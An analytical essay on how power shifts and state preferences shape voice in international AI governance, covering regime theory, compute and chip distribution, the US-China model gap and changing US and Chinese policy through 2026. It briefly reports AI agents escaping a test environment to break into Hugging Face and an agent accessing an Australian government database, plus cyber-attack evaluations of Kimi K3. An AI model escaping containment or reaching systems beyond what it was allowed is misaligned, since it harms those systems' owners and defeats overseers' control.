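# How Shifts in Power and State Preferences Shape Who Has a Voice in AI Governance

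## Power, preferences and voice in international regimes

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the United Nations General Assembly's annual General Debate addressed artificial intelligence (AI), up from five in 2022. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave the count and added that more delegations had spoken on AI than on climate change or human rights, Xinhua reported in *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Meanwhile, the most capable models came from companies in two countries, the United States and China.

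International AI governance is the attempt by states and the organisations they have founded to agree on how people may develop and use AI. Most governments now want a say in it, though very few have a domestic company that can build a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). AI from foreign companies can still affect their countries. For example, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that on 23 September, during the UN General Debate, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent of the American company OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database. Who gets a say depends partly on who has power and on what governments want, and both have been changing while negotiators are still writing the rules.

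### Power, preference and position

*Power* is the ability to get the outcomes one wants. A state may have it because its companies train frontier models. A state without such companies may still have power if it makes a machine that every advanced chip factory needs. A state that can leave a negotiation and still get most of what it wanted has another kind of power, because the others need its agreement more than it needs theirs.

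A *preference* is how an actor ranks possible outcomes, and a *position* is what the actor says or votes for in a negotiation. Suppose a government's first choice is that all states limit the training of frontier models, its second is that none do, and its last is that it alone does. If it expects other states to cheat, it votes against a treaty. If someone then invents a reliable way to detect cheating, it votes in favour, changing its position while its preference stays the same.

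The distinction between preferences and strategies comes from *Taking Preferences Seriously* (Moravcsik, 1997), which restates the liberal theory of international relations, in which the demands of domestic groups explain what states do. Moravcsik defines preferences as independent of what other states are doing, so anything a government adopts in response to a rival is strategy. On this definition, a government that restricts chip exports because a competitor is catching up has changed its strategy, while one that comes to want different things because a new domestic AI industry has won over the ministries has changed its preference. Speeches and votes show only positions, so a claim that a state's preference has shifted needs other evidence, such as which domestic groups gained or lost access to decision-makers.

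Those groups matter because no government represents all its citizens equally. Moravcsik describes representative institutions as a "transmission belt" that carries the wishes of some individuals and groups into policy more fully than those of others. Which groups are favored can change, so when a country seems from abroad to have changed its preferences, one coalition may have replaced another.

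Moravcsik also claims more broadly that the pattern of preferences among states matters more in world politics than the pattern of capabilities. Realists hold the reverse. In AI governance, the two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict the same vote. When a leading state rejects a new international body, it may be strong enough to do without one, or its current leaders may dislike such bodies regardless of the country's strength. The explanations can be distinguished only when one factor changes and the other doesn't, as when a new government takes office but the country's lead in AI stays the same.

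### Regimes, and why AI has a complex of them

A *regime* is the set of shared rules, norms and decision procedures by which states govern an issue. The standard account is that of Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, who counts four parts. An imaginary regime for AI incidents shows what each would be:

- Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct: an AI system that escapes control in one country can do damage in another.
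- Norms are standards of behaviour, put as rights and obligations: the state where the developer sits ought to warn the others.
- Rules are specific commands and prohibitions: the warning goes out within 24 hours.
- Decision-making procedures are the practices for reaching collective choices: the members can change the deadline by a two-thirds vote.

Krasner distinguishes one-off agreements from regimes, whose purpose is to make such agreements easier. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). By Krasner's distinction this is an agreement, but it would become a regime if the two sides came to share expectations about what each owes the other when something goes wrong, and met them even when staying silent would better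 serve their short-term interests.

Krasner holds that new rules or procedures are changes within a regime, while new principles or norms make it a different regime. But parties to the same reform can disagree about which kind of change it is. When the world trade rules of the 1970s gave developing countries special treatment, the industrial states called it a temporary exception to the norm of equal treatment. Speakers for the developing countries saw a new norm of redistribution replacing the old one. The same disagreement can arise over any AI body that reserves seats for poorer states, with some members regarding the seats as a courtesy within the existing order and others as the start of a different one.

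AI has no single regime of this kind. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes a *regime complex*, in which several bodies and agreements overlap on one issue and none is in charge of the rest. Trade, by contrast, has the World Trade Organization at its centre. The paper draws on a Council of Europe inventory that attributes 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021 to international organisations and 154 to national authorities, with international organisations moving ahead in 2020. These counts are a poor measure of force, since most of the initiatives are soft law, meaning non-binding guidelines, principles and recommendations.

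Studies of other regime complexes have found that early rules shape later ones (path dependence), that governments choose whichever forum suits them (venue shopping), and that parallel negotiations produce contradictory rules. Tallberg and colleagues treated it as an open question whether AI governance would follow the same patterns. By autumn 2026, it had at least the variety of forums needed for them to occur. The Center on International Cooperation saw governance moving on three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN processes open to everyone.

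The main bodies and agreements up to December 2026, for orientation:

- May 2019: The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market democracies, adopts its AI Principles.
- June 2020: Fourteen states and the European Union launch the Global Partnership on AI.
- November 2021: The member states of UNESCO adopt a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- October 2023: The G7 issues guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
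- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly passes its first resolution devoted to AI.
- May 2024: South Korea and the United Kingdom host the second summit, in Seoul.
- May 2024: The Council of Europe adopts a Framework Convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
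- September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, which includes commitments on AI.
- November 2024: Government AI safety institutes hold the first meeting of their international network.
- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- July 2025: China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- August 2025: The General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, which the United Nations lists among the highlights of that session.
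- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- September 2026: The UN Security Council holds its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree on their AI dialogue and incident channel.

### Representation, voice and influence

*Representation* means having a seat, a delegate or a vote in a body. *Voice* means having the chance to speak and be heard before the body settles a rule. *Influence* means affecting the rule it adopts. The 128 delegations that raised AI in New York had representation and voice, but in a debate that adopts no rules. Two states had seats in the talks on the incident channel, and Australia, with its health database, was not one of them.

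Tallberg and colleagues draw similar distinctions for companies and campaign groups. They ask separately what these actors want, whether a body lets them in, whether they take part, and whether they change the result. The evidence they cite from other fields suggests that taking part depends heavily on money. The same is plausible for governments. For example, a ministry with one official for all digital policy can hold a seat in five organisations but prepare properly for perhaps one.

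Actors can also have influence without a formal seat. Moravcsik observes that in domestic politics, being able to leave easily can substitute for formal representation, because a government has to take account of people who can move their assets elsewhere. A developer that could move its data centres to another country is in the same position, and officials will pay attention to it even though it has no vote.

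Influence is by far the hardest of the three to establish. Seats are recorded, and speeches usually are too, but to show influence you have to know what the rule would have been without it. A small state whose demands appear in the final text may have persuaded the others, or it may just have wanted the same thing as the strongest member.

### Power shifts in Dafoe's research agenda

Early work on AI governance treated the connection between shifting power and the design of institutions as a problem to study. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists "shifts and volatility in national power" among the dangers of advanced AI and warns that a great power might start a preventive war because it fears such a shift. Dafoe tentatively suggests that cooperation is more likely when the parties see large gains from agreeing, trust one another,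 share an idea of what compliance would look like, can verify it quickly, and have little to fear from being cheated. The last condition depends partly on power, because no one will sign an agreement if a cheater could overtake everyone else before they respond.

Dafoe thought AI did badly on most of these counts. One exception was the gains, if the parties came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence. The other was trust, because he judged in 2018 that relations between China and the West were still fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

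The agenda also describes four possible international agencies, from weakest to strongest. The first would write safety standards. The second, modelled on the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also verify compliance and authorise states to punish violations. The third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would control the technology outright, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. The great powers would have to give up more to a stronger agency, and it would matter more who votes in it. Dafoe therefore asks who should be entitled to decide what, and by what voting rules. He wants the answers built into institutions "when the stakes are relatively low" and nobody yet knows who will end up with the wealth.

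The case for agreeing on rules early has merit, because people who don't know whether they will be winners have some reason to accept fair terms. But early rules also preserve the advantages of those who took part in making them, and in AI these were seldom the countries with the least capability. Dafoe (2022) later placed security competition among great powers among the hardest dynamics to govern, which suggests that the window for early agreement may be narrow.

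### From AI development to voice, and back

Put together, these ideas give a causal chain:

1. AI development changes the power of states, and changes what they want.
2. Power and preferences at the time of founding shape the rules of a new body.
3. Those rules determine who has a seat, a vote and a hearing.
4. Voice affects later rules, and through them later power and preferences.

Any of these links could fail, and the oldest objection concerns the rules in the middle. Susan Strange, as Krasner reports, thought that regimes hardly existed apart from the interests and bargaining power beneath them, and were "only too easily upset" when either changed. If she is right, votes and seats will promptly follow power, and a weak state will gain nothing lasting from a good founding rule. Krasner takes regimes to be more than arrangements that change with every shift in power. A companion article,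 *Regimes and the limits of realism* (1982), identifies two observable things that would show this: lags, where power has moved and the regime has not, and feedback, where the regime alters the power and interests that produced it. For example, a lag occurs when a state keeps its old share of votes decades after its economic weight has shrunk, which Strange's view has trouble explaining.

Many of the contributors Krasner introduces think that regimes matter when states acting separately would all end up worse off than if they acted together. Two governments are in this situation if each rushes out a model for fear of the other, though both would prefer to test it longer. Where states care only about being ahead, one side's gain is the other's loss and a regime cannot help them, which is how Krasner explains why there are so few regimes in military security. AI involves both situations. Dafoe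 defines a technology race by its large rewards for relative advantage, whereas an escaped agent that breaks into other people's databases is a problem for everyone. The room for rules, and so for a voice in them, depends on which situation governments believe they are in.

The idea that voice in turn affects power has the least evidence behind it. Tallberg and colleagues expect the rules now being made to affect differences in power and the distribution of wealth for years. This seems likely, but the AI bodies are too new to confirm it. Older institutions have a longer record. Members of the International Monetary Fund, for example, have been arguing over their voting shares since the 1940s.

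## How AI capability is distributed among states and how the distribution has moved

No statistic for AI capability is as widely accepted as the economic statistics that members of the International Monetary Fund use when they argue over voting shares. Analysts judge a country's strength by its compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models), its part in making chips, its models, its researchers, or how much people use the technology, and the results differ by measure. China has nearly caught up with the United States since 2023 in the test scores of its best models, but the United States still has five to seven times as much compute.

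### Compute

Because AI chips differ in speed, researchers convert them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. The world had about 17.1 million of these units at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a country that only doubles its compute in a year ends up with a smaller share.

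In *GPU Clusters*, the research group Epoch AI adds up the performance of the large clusters it knows of and estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world total in May 2025 and China had 15%. Its newer estimate, listed in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and domestic production. According to this estimate, 72% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Because the methods differ, the lower Chinese figure is not evidence that China's share fell.

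Both estimates may understate China's compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Smuggled chips also do not appear in official records. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all Chinese compute. But even at the highest figure, China would have only about a sixth of the world total, so missing data are unlikely to explain the American lead.

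The larger change since before the AI boom has been among lower-ranked states. Germany, Japan and France were traditional leaders in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI finds that all three now play marginal roles in AI clusters, mainly because large technology companies, most of them American, have built so much. The number of data centres in a country does not reflect this change. Stanford counts 529 in Germany and 449 in China, though China has far more AI compute.

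Most countries have hardly any AI capability. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps the sites of the biggest cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity. It classes countries that host chips suited to training models as the Compute North, those whose chips are better suited to running models as the Compute South, and those that host no public cloud AI chips as Compute Deserts. The distinction matters for governance because a state can most easily inspect and regulate the data centres on its own territory.

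A pilot study described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* found that in 2023 only 13 OECD members hosted public cloud compute fit for training advanced models. A later worldwide census by the same Oxford researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, found AI compute in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that more than 150 countries had virtually no access to the compute needed for training.

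The same census counted 26 hubs in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, but these totals don't show how many chips each hub has. Hosting a hub also doesn't guarantee control of it, so Hawkins and colleagues ask which countries' companies own the data centres and which supplied the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, which covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, estimates that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. Washington could use its authority over those companies to regulate chips that are already abroad.

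### Chips and the power of a bottleneck

Export statistics can understate a country's power in the chip industry, because they measure the value of all chips sold across borders and not which ones the buyers could get elsewhere. The United States accounted for only 5% of world chip exports in 2023, against 20% for Hong Kong, 18% for Taiwan and 14% for China, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025).

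Making an advanced AI chip takes a sequence of steps, and at several of them there are only one or a few possible suppliers:

1. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip.
2. The manufacturer needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked the industry, lists the Dutch company ASML as their sole supplier.
3. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip.
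4. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor. Its leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.
5. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that fabricated processors, memory and packaging have all been in tight supply since 2023. A chip needs all three, so a supplier's power comes from what others would lose if it refused to sell, and lasts until they find a substitute. The Netherlands has this power, though Stanford's chart of notable AI models for 2025 does not include it.

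American export controls use this dependence by forbidding the sale of advanced chips and equipment to certain countries. In 2023 Washington extended them to more states beyond China, notably the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as the compute researcher Lennart Heim recounted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The controls still have a strong effect. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

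The controls also don't block all access to chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a discrepancy that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. There is also a legal route. Heim points out that a company can build a data centre in a third country and use the chips remotely.

Each time a bottleneck's owner refuses to supply a customer, the customer has more reason to develop an alternative. Owning a bottleneck can also be dangerous. Stanford's report calls the global hardware supply chain fragile because so much of it runs through one Taiwanese company, TSMC, although it began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025. No country owns all the bottlenecks, so an American embargo on chips works only as long as Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers cooperate, which gives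 their governments bargaining power. Brookings (2026) finds concentrated choke points at every layer of AI, from critical minerals and energy to talent, and recommends that states diversify their suppliers and partners instead of trying to produce everything themselves.

### Leading models, and how far behind China is

Institutions in the United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 30 and those in South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. This simple count depends on Epoch AI's judgement of what is notable and gives a record-breaking system the same weight as a small, much-cited one, so a comparison of the best models is more informative.

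The test-score gap between the best American and the best Chinese model fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In a separate series by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was around 3% by October, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

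The gap between the best American and Chinese models appears to have narrowed less sharply when it is measured in months. This measure is how long ago an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. That date is hard to determine because companies release models at intervals, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose the best American model scores 140 in January and its successor scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in September. China is eight months behind if measured from the January model and two months behind if measured from the July model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 145 in April, which makes the gap five months.

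Epoch AI found, using an index of many tests, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. These estimates give little sign that the gap is steadily shrinking. But Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it had shrunk from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough to two to three months after it. China Daily is state-owned and CAISI is a US government agency, so neither is disinterested.

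On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat the newest American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it above Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, but below the newer Claude Fable 5 on longer tasks that a model carries out by itself. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

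Tests of hacking ability support the more cautious view. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, with 41 known software flaws, the best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers ran only a selection of their cyber evaluations, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

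Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain such uneven results. It can bring a model close to the stronger model on common tasks but leave it weaker on others. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents the cyber results as some support for the accusation.

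The score gap can also shrink while the time gap stays the same, because a test can no longer separate good models once they all score near the top. Mowshowitz adds that "the months are denser now", meaning that when progress speeds up, a six-month lag covers a larger difference in ability than it used to. Forecasts diverge as well. Seven weeks after China Daily reported the record low of 3%, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

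### Open-weight models for countries that cannot train their own

Kimi K3 is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download the numbers that make it work, run it on their own machines and adapt it. The leading American models are closed, so a ministry or hospital abroad can use one only as long as the company and the US government allow it. Open weights give other countries an outside option (what they can get if they refuse a deal). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 is also much cheaper to run than the leading American models, and that the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads.

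Open-weight models are a good option by recent standards. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published by Epoch AI, finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Edwards and Emberson had estimated the lag at three months in October 2025, so open models are keeping pace but not catching up. The UK institute's estimate of the lag, however, fell from six to ten months at the start of 2025 to four to seven months.

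But a country still needs chips to run a model it downloads. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Storing them at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, or 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and serving users takes more. A Compute Desert would have to import those chips or rent them abroad. Smaller open models need much less memory but are less capable.

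Supply is the other weak point. Chatham House notes that Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to keep downloading their models. Beijing can't recall weights that are already on foreign machines, but a country that depends on the next release would be exposed to Chinese decisions as it now is to American ones. Weights that can't be recalled are also a danger. The UK institute, quoted by The Decoder, sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in open models with growing hacking capabilities.

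### Talent and research

Stanford's report counts people who have produced AI research, data sets or models. In 2025 the United States had 220,520 of them, India 50,460, Germany 48,520, the United Kingdom 34,370 and Canada 31,450. Switzerland and Singapore had the most per capita. The data leave out China, so they can't be used to compare it with the United States.

Flows of AI talent between countries have changed more than the stocks within them. America's net gain of AI authors and inventors, as a 12-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. India had the largest net loss in 2025, at 16.9. Emigration is a long-standing problem for developing countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. The falling American intake might lead more of these people to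 stay home, but India's losses suggest that this hasn't happened there yet.

China has narrowed the American lead in highly cited AI research. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, 64 had authors in the United States and 33 had authors in China. For 2024, the numbers were 46 and 41. The shift in patents is larger. The American share of AI patents granted worldwide fell from 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1% in 2024, when China's share was 74.2%. But American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents from 2010 to 2024, while Chinese patents received 30%. Inventors tend to cite patents from their own country, so citation shares are an imperfect measure of quality.

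### Adoption

Adoption has the shortest record of the five and can't be compared with 2019, because ChatGPT, which made AI a mass product, appeared only in November 2022. China currently does better on usage than on revenue. China Daily reports that a DeepSeek model was the most used in the 30 days to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform where developers choose among many companies' models, and that other Chinese models were also in the top ten. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese models are cheap or free, so they can be widely used without earning much. Downloads and usage show how far a country's technology has spread, while revenue helps pay for the next generation of models.

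In much of the developing world, adoption faces a more basic limit, because many people are offline and even a free model is of little use to them. Okolo and Raji cite 2024 figures that put internet use at 27% of people in low-income countries, 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide.

### Two indices, two rankings

Governments and consultants like to combine such measures into a single index, which requires weights, and the weights can decide the result. Take four middle powers and two of Stanford's figures for 2025: notable models, and AI authors and inventors. Each country's share is its part of the four-country total. If *w* is the weight on models, then:

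score = *w* × share of models + (1 − *w*) × share of talent

Index A sets *w* at one half. Index B reasonably sets it at one quarter, because the counts are so small that a single release can double a country's total.

| Country | Models | Share of models | Authors and inventors | Share of talent | Index A | Index B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 62.5% | 5,960 | 6.6% | 34.5 (1st) | 20.6 (3rd) |
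| United Kingdom | 1 | 12.5% | 34,370 | 37.9% | 25.2 (2nd) | 31.6 (1st) |
| Canada | 1 | 12.5% | 31,450 | 34.7% | 23.6 (3rd) | 29.2 (2nd) |
| France | 1 | 12.5% | 18,820 | 20.8% | 16.6 (4th) | 18.7 (4th) |

South Korea comes first whenever models count for more than about 39% of the score, and last when they count for less than about 22%. If a new AI body reserved a seat for the strongest middle power, South Korea would argue for Index A and the United Kingdom for Index B, and both could do so legitimately. Both indices also leave out memory chips, although two of the three leading makers are in South Korea. Similarly, an index with enough weight on granted patents puts China ahead of the United States, while one with enough weight on compute puts the United States ahead.

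### Which claims hold under every measure

The United States and China are far ahead of all other states in compute, notable models, highly cited papers and patents, but not in chip-making. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea can each stop chip production that neither the United States nor China could quickly replace. A negotiator who looked only at size would therefore underestimate these three.

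Chinese models have come closer to American ones since 2023 on every series of test scores cited here. The evidence for a narrowing gap is weaker when the gap is measured in months, because the estimates for early 2026 are about the same as the average since 2023, and those made after Kimi K3 range from a few weeks to six months. China has caught up on some tasks, such as front-end coding, but not in hacking. The United States attracts far fewer researchers and holds a much smaller share of patents than it used to, but it still has most of the world's compute.

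Developing countries can now get much better models than they could in 2023, and for many of them this may be the most important change. But nearly all of them remain close to zero on the measures of production, and their access to these models depends on chips they don't make and on Chinese companies' willingness to keep publishing weights.

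## How the aims of the United States and China have changed

In March 2024 the United States led the UN General Assembly to adopt its first resolution on AI. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation recounts. China, by contrast, used to seek influence mainly by selling equipment abroad and now also sponsors UN texts and founds international organisations. The balance of power between the two countries shifted gradually over the same years, whereas the largest change in American policy took less than a week.

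### Four causes of a change in aims

A state can come to want something different from international rules for at least four reasons, and each would leave different traces:

- Its relative position changes. A leading state gives up the most when everyone accepts limits, so limits should appeal more to states that are behind. Policy should then change as the gap does. The direction is hard to predict, though, because a leader that expects a rival to overtake it may want an agreement that freezes the ranking.
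- It learns something new about the risk. An accident or a test result convinces officials that a danger is real. Such news crosses borders, so several governments should move the same way at about the same time.
- A new government or a different set of domestic interests takes charge. Policy should then change soon afterwards, and in several fields at once, even if nothing abroad is different.
- It comes to depend on others for chips, customers or votes. It should then ask for rules that stop suppliers from cutting it off, and court the states whose support it needs.

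Only a change of government or of domestic interests clearly changes a state's preferences in Moravcsik's sense. The other causes change what a state can get or what it expects to happen, so its position can change while its preferences stay the same. For example, a ruling party that has always ranked its own control above economic growth will start to call for safeguards if it decides that advanced AI threatens that control. Over the years, these causes can change preferences too, because a country that can't import chips will build a chip industry, which becomes a domestic interest with its own demands.

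A government's conduct at home is a reasonable substitute for the documents that could show a changed preference, such as cabinet papers, which usually stay closed for decades. A government that imposes or lifts safety rules on its own companies is not mainly bargaining with other countries. If it gives up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of a position, it probably holds that position sincerely. But if it goes back to its old position as soon as the old circumstances return, its preference probably never changed.

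### The American reversal of January 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to notify the government when they trained very powerful models and to share their safety test results. The order set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used in training at the time. Five months later the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that can't operate in line with human rights law, but it is not binding and does not cover military uses. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it.

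The Biden administration continued this approach until it left office. In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations billed as a signature event of the American Council presidency. Blinken praised AI's use in finding drugs and predicting disasters, but warned of cyberattacks that are harder to trace and of governments that use AI to watch journalists, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. The British delegate thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance and for the General Assembly's first resolution on AI (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

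On 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days later he made American dominance in AI the official goal. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the effects abroad. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the priority was to win the AI race and treated safety concerns as a hindrance. A year later in New Delhi, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the world should use the American "stack", everything from the chips up. The administration's AI Action Plan contains little on diplomacy beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The State Department lost staff and money for cyber diplomacy. At the start of 2026, the United States left the Freedom Online Coalition, which deals with digital rights, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which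 deals with training in cyber policy.

Kratsios's warning of September 2026 was much the same as the message he had given the Security Council a year earlier, during the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) debate. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving commentary, interprets the earlier speech as a notice that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States meant to lead in AI permanently. In June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg offered other countries an alternative called "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Helberg argued that a country doesn't need to build and control its whole technology supply chain as long as it can contribute to the next breakthroughs, which it can do in partnership with other free-market economies.

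Of the four causes, the change of government fits this turn best. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order six months before Trump took office, the day DeepSeek released the R1 model that alarmed American investors, so a new relative position can't have been the trigger. Nor had any discovery made AI look safer. The change came immediately and extended to neighbouring fields such as internet freedom, as one would expect from a new coalition. It also began with domestic policy. Trump didn't need to free American laboratories from reporting their tests to bargain harder with other countries, which suggests that the government's preference changed along with its bargaining position.

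It is less clear which domestic interests the new policy serves. Two of the largest AI companies have publicly asked for the opposite, so the government may not simply be speaking for the industry. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that self-regulation was no longer enough and that governments should set global standards, according to *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026). The government's programme for promoting AI exports has also disappointed some of the firms it is meant to help. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department announced 78 applicants, and cites a Politico report that many of the biggest AI companies doubted the incentives would raise foreign sales much. Chipmakers, investors or voters who dislike regulation may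 have more influence than the AI laboratories, but showing this would take evidence about who has access to the White House.

The American government has a low opinion of international bodies, but it has built Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of semiconductors and critical minerals. Zweifel-Keegan counts 24 signatories. The change of government doesn't explain why the United States built this group. It wants agreements with foreign suppliers because it can't make advanced chips without their machines, factories and memory, and it has no similar need of the General Assembly.

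### From "hoax" to "joint guardrails"

In September 2026 Amodei again called for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and coordinated international guardrails. Trump called concern about AI safety a hoax and said the only guardrail needed was a president with a high IQ, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September and urged safeguards, Trump resisted them, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his stance even with Xi's.

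Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump still opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi again asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, however, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of American and Chinese statements, quotes the remark and adds that China's official record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

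New information about risk is a more plausible cause of this turn than a change of government, because the president was the same. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. That breach did not persuade Trump by itself, since he made the "hoax" remark two months after it. Later incidents, such as the one Australia disclosed the day before Xi's visit, may have done more to persuade him, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

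Trump may also have had the same order of preference all along: an understanding with China alone, then no rules at all, and last a global regulator. Trump could then oppose global rules on 19 November and welcome joint guardrails with Xi on 20 November without a change of mind. The word "hoax" is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because someone who sees no danger gains little from guardrails. Either Trump exaggerated in September, or came to take the danger more seriously, or made a diplomatic gesture that required no concessions. The content of the guardrails would help to decide between these possibilities, but neither government had made it public by early December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports fresh American curbs on AI chips around the time of the summit, which suggests that the wish to stay ahead of China had not weakened.

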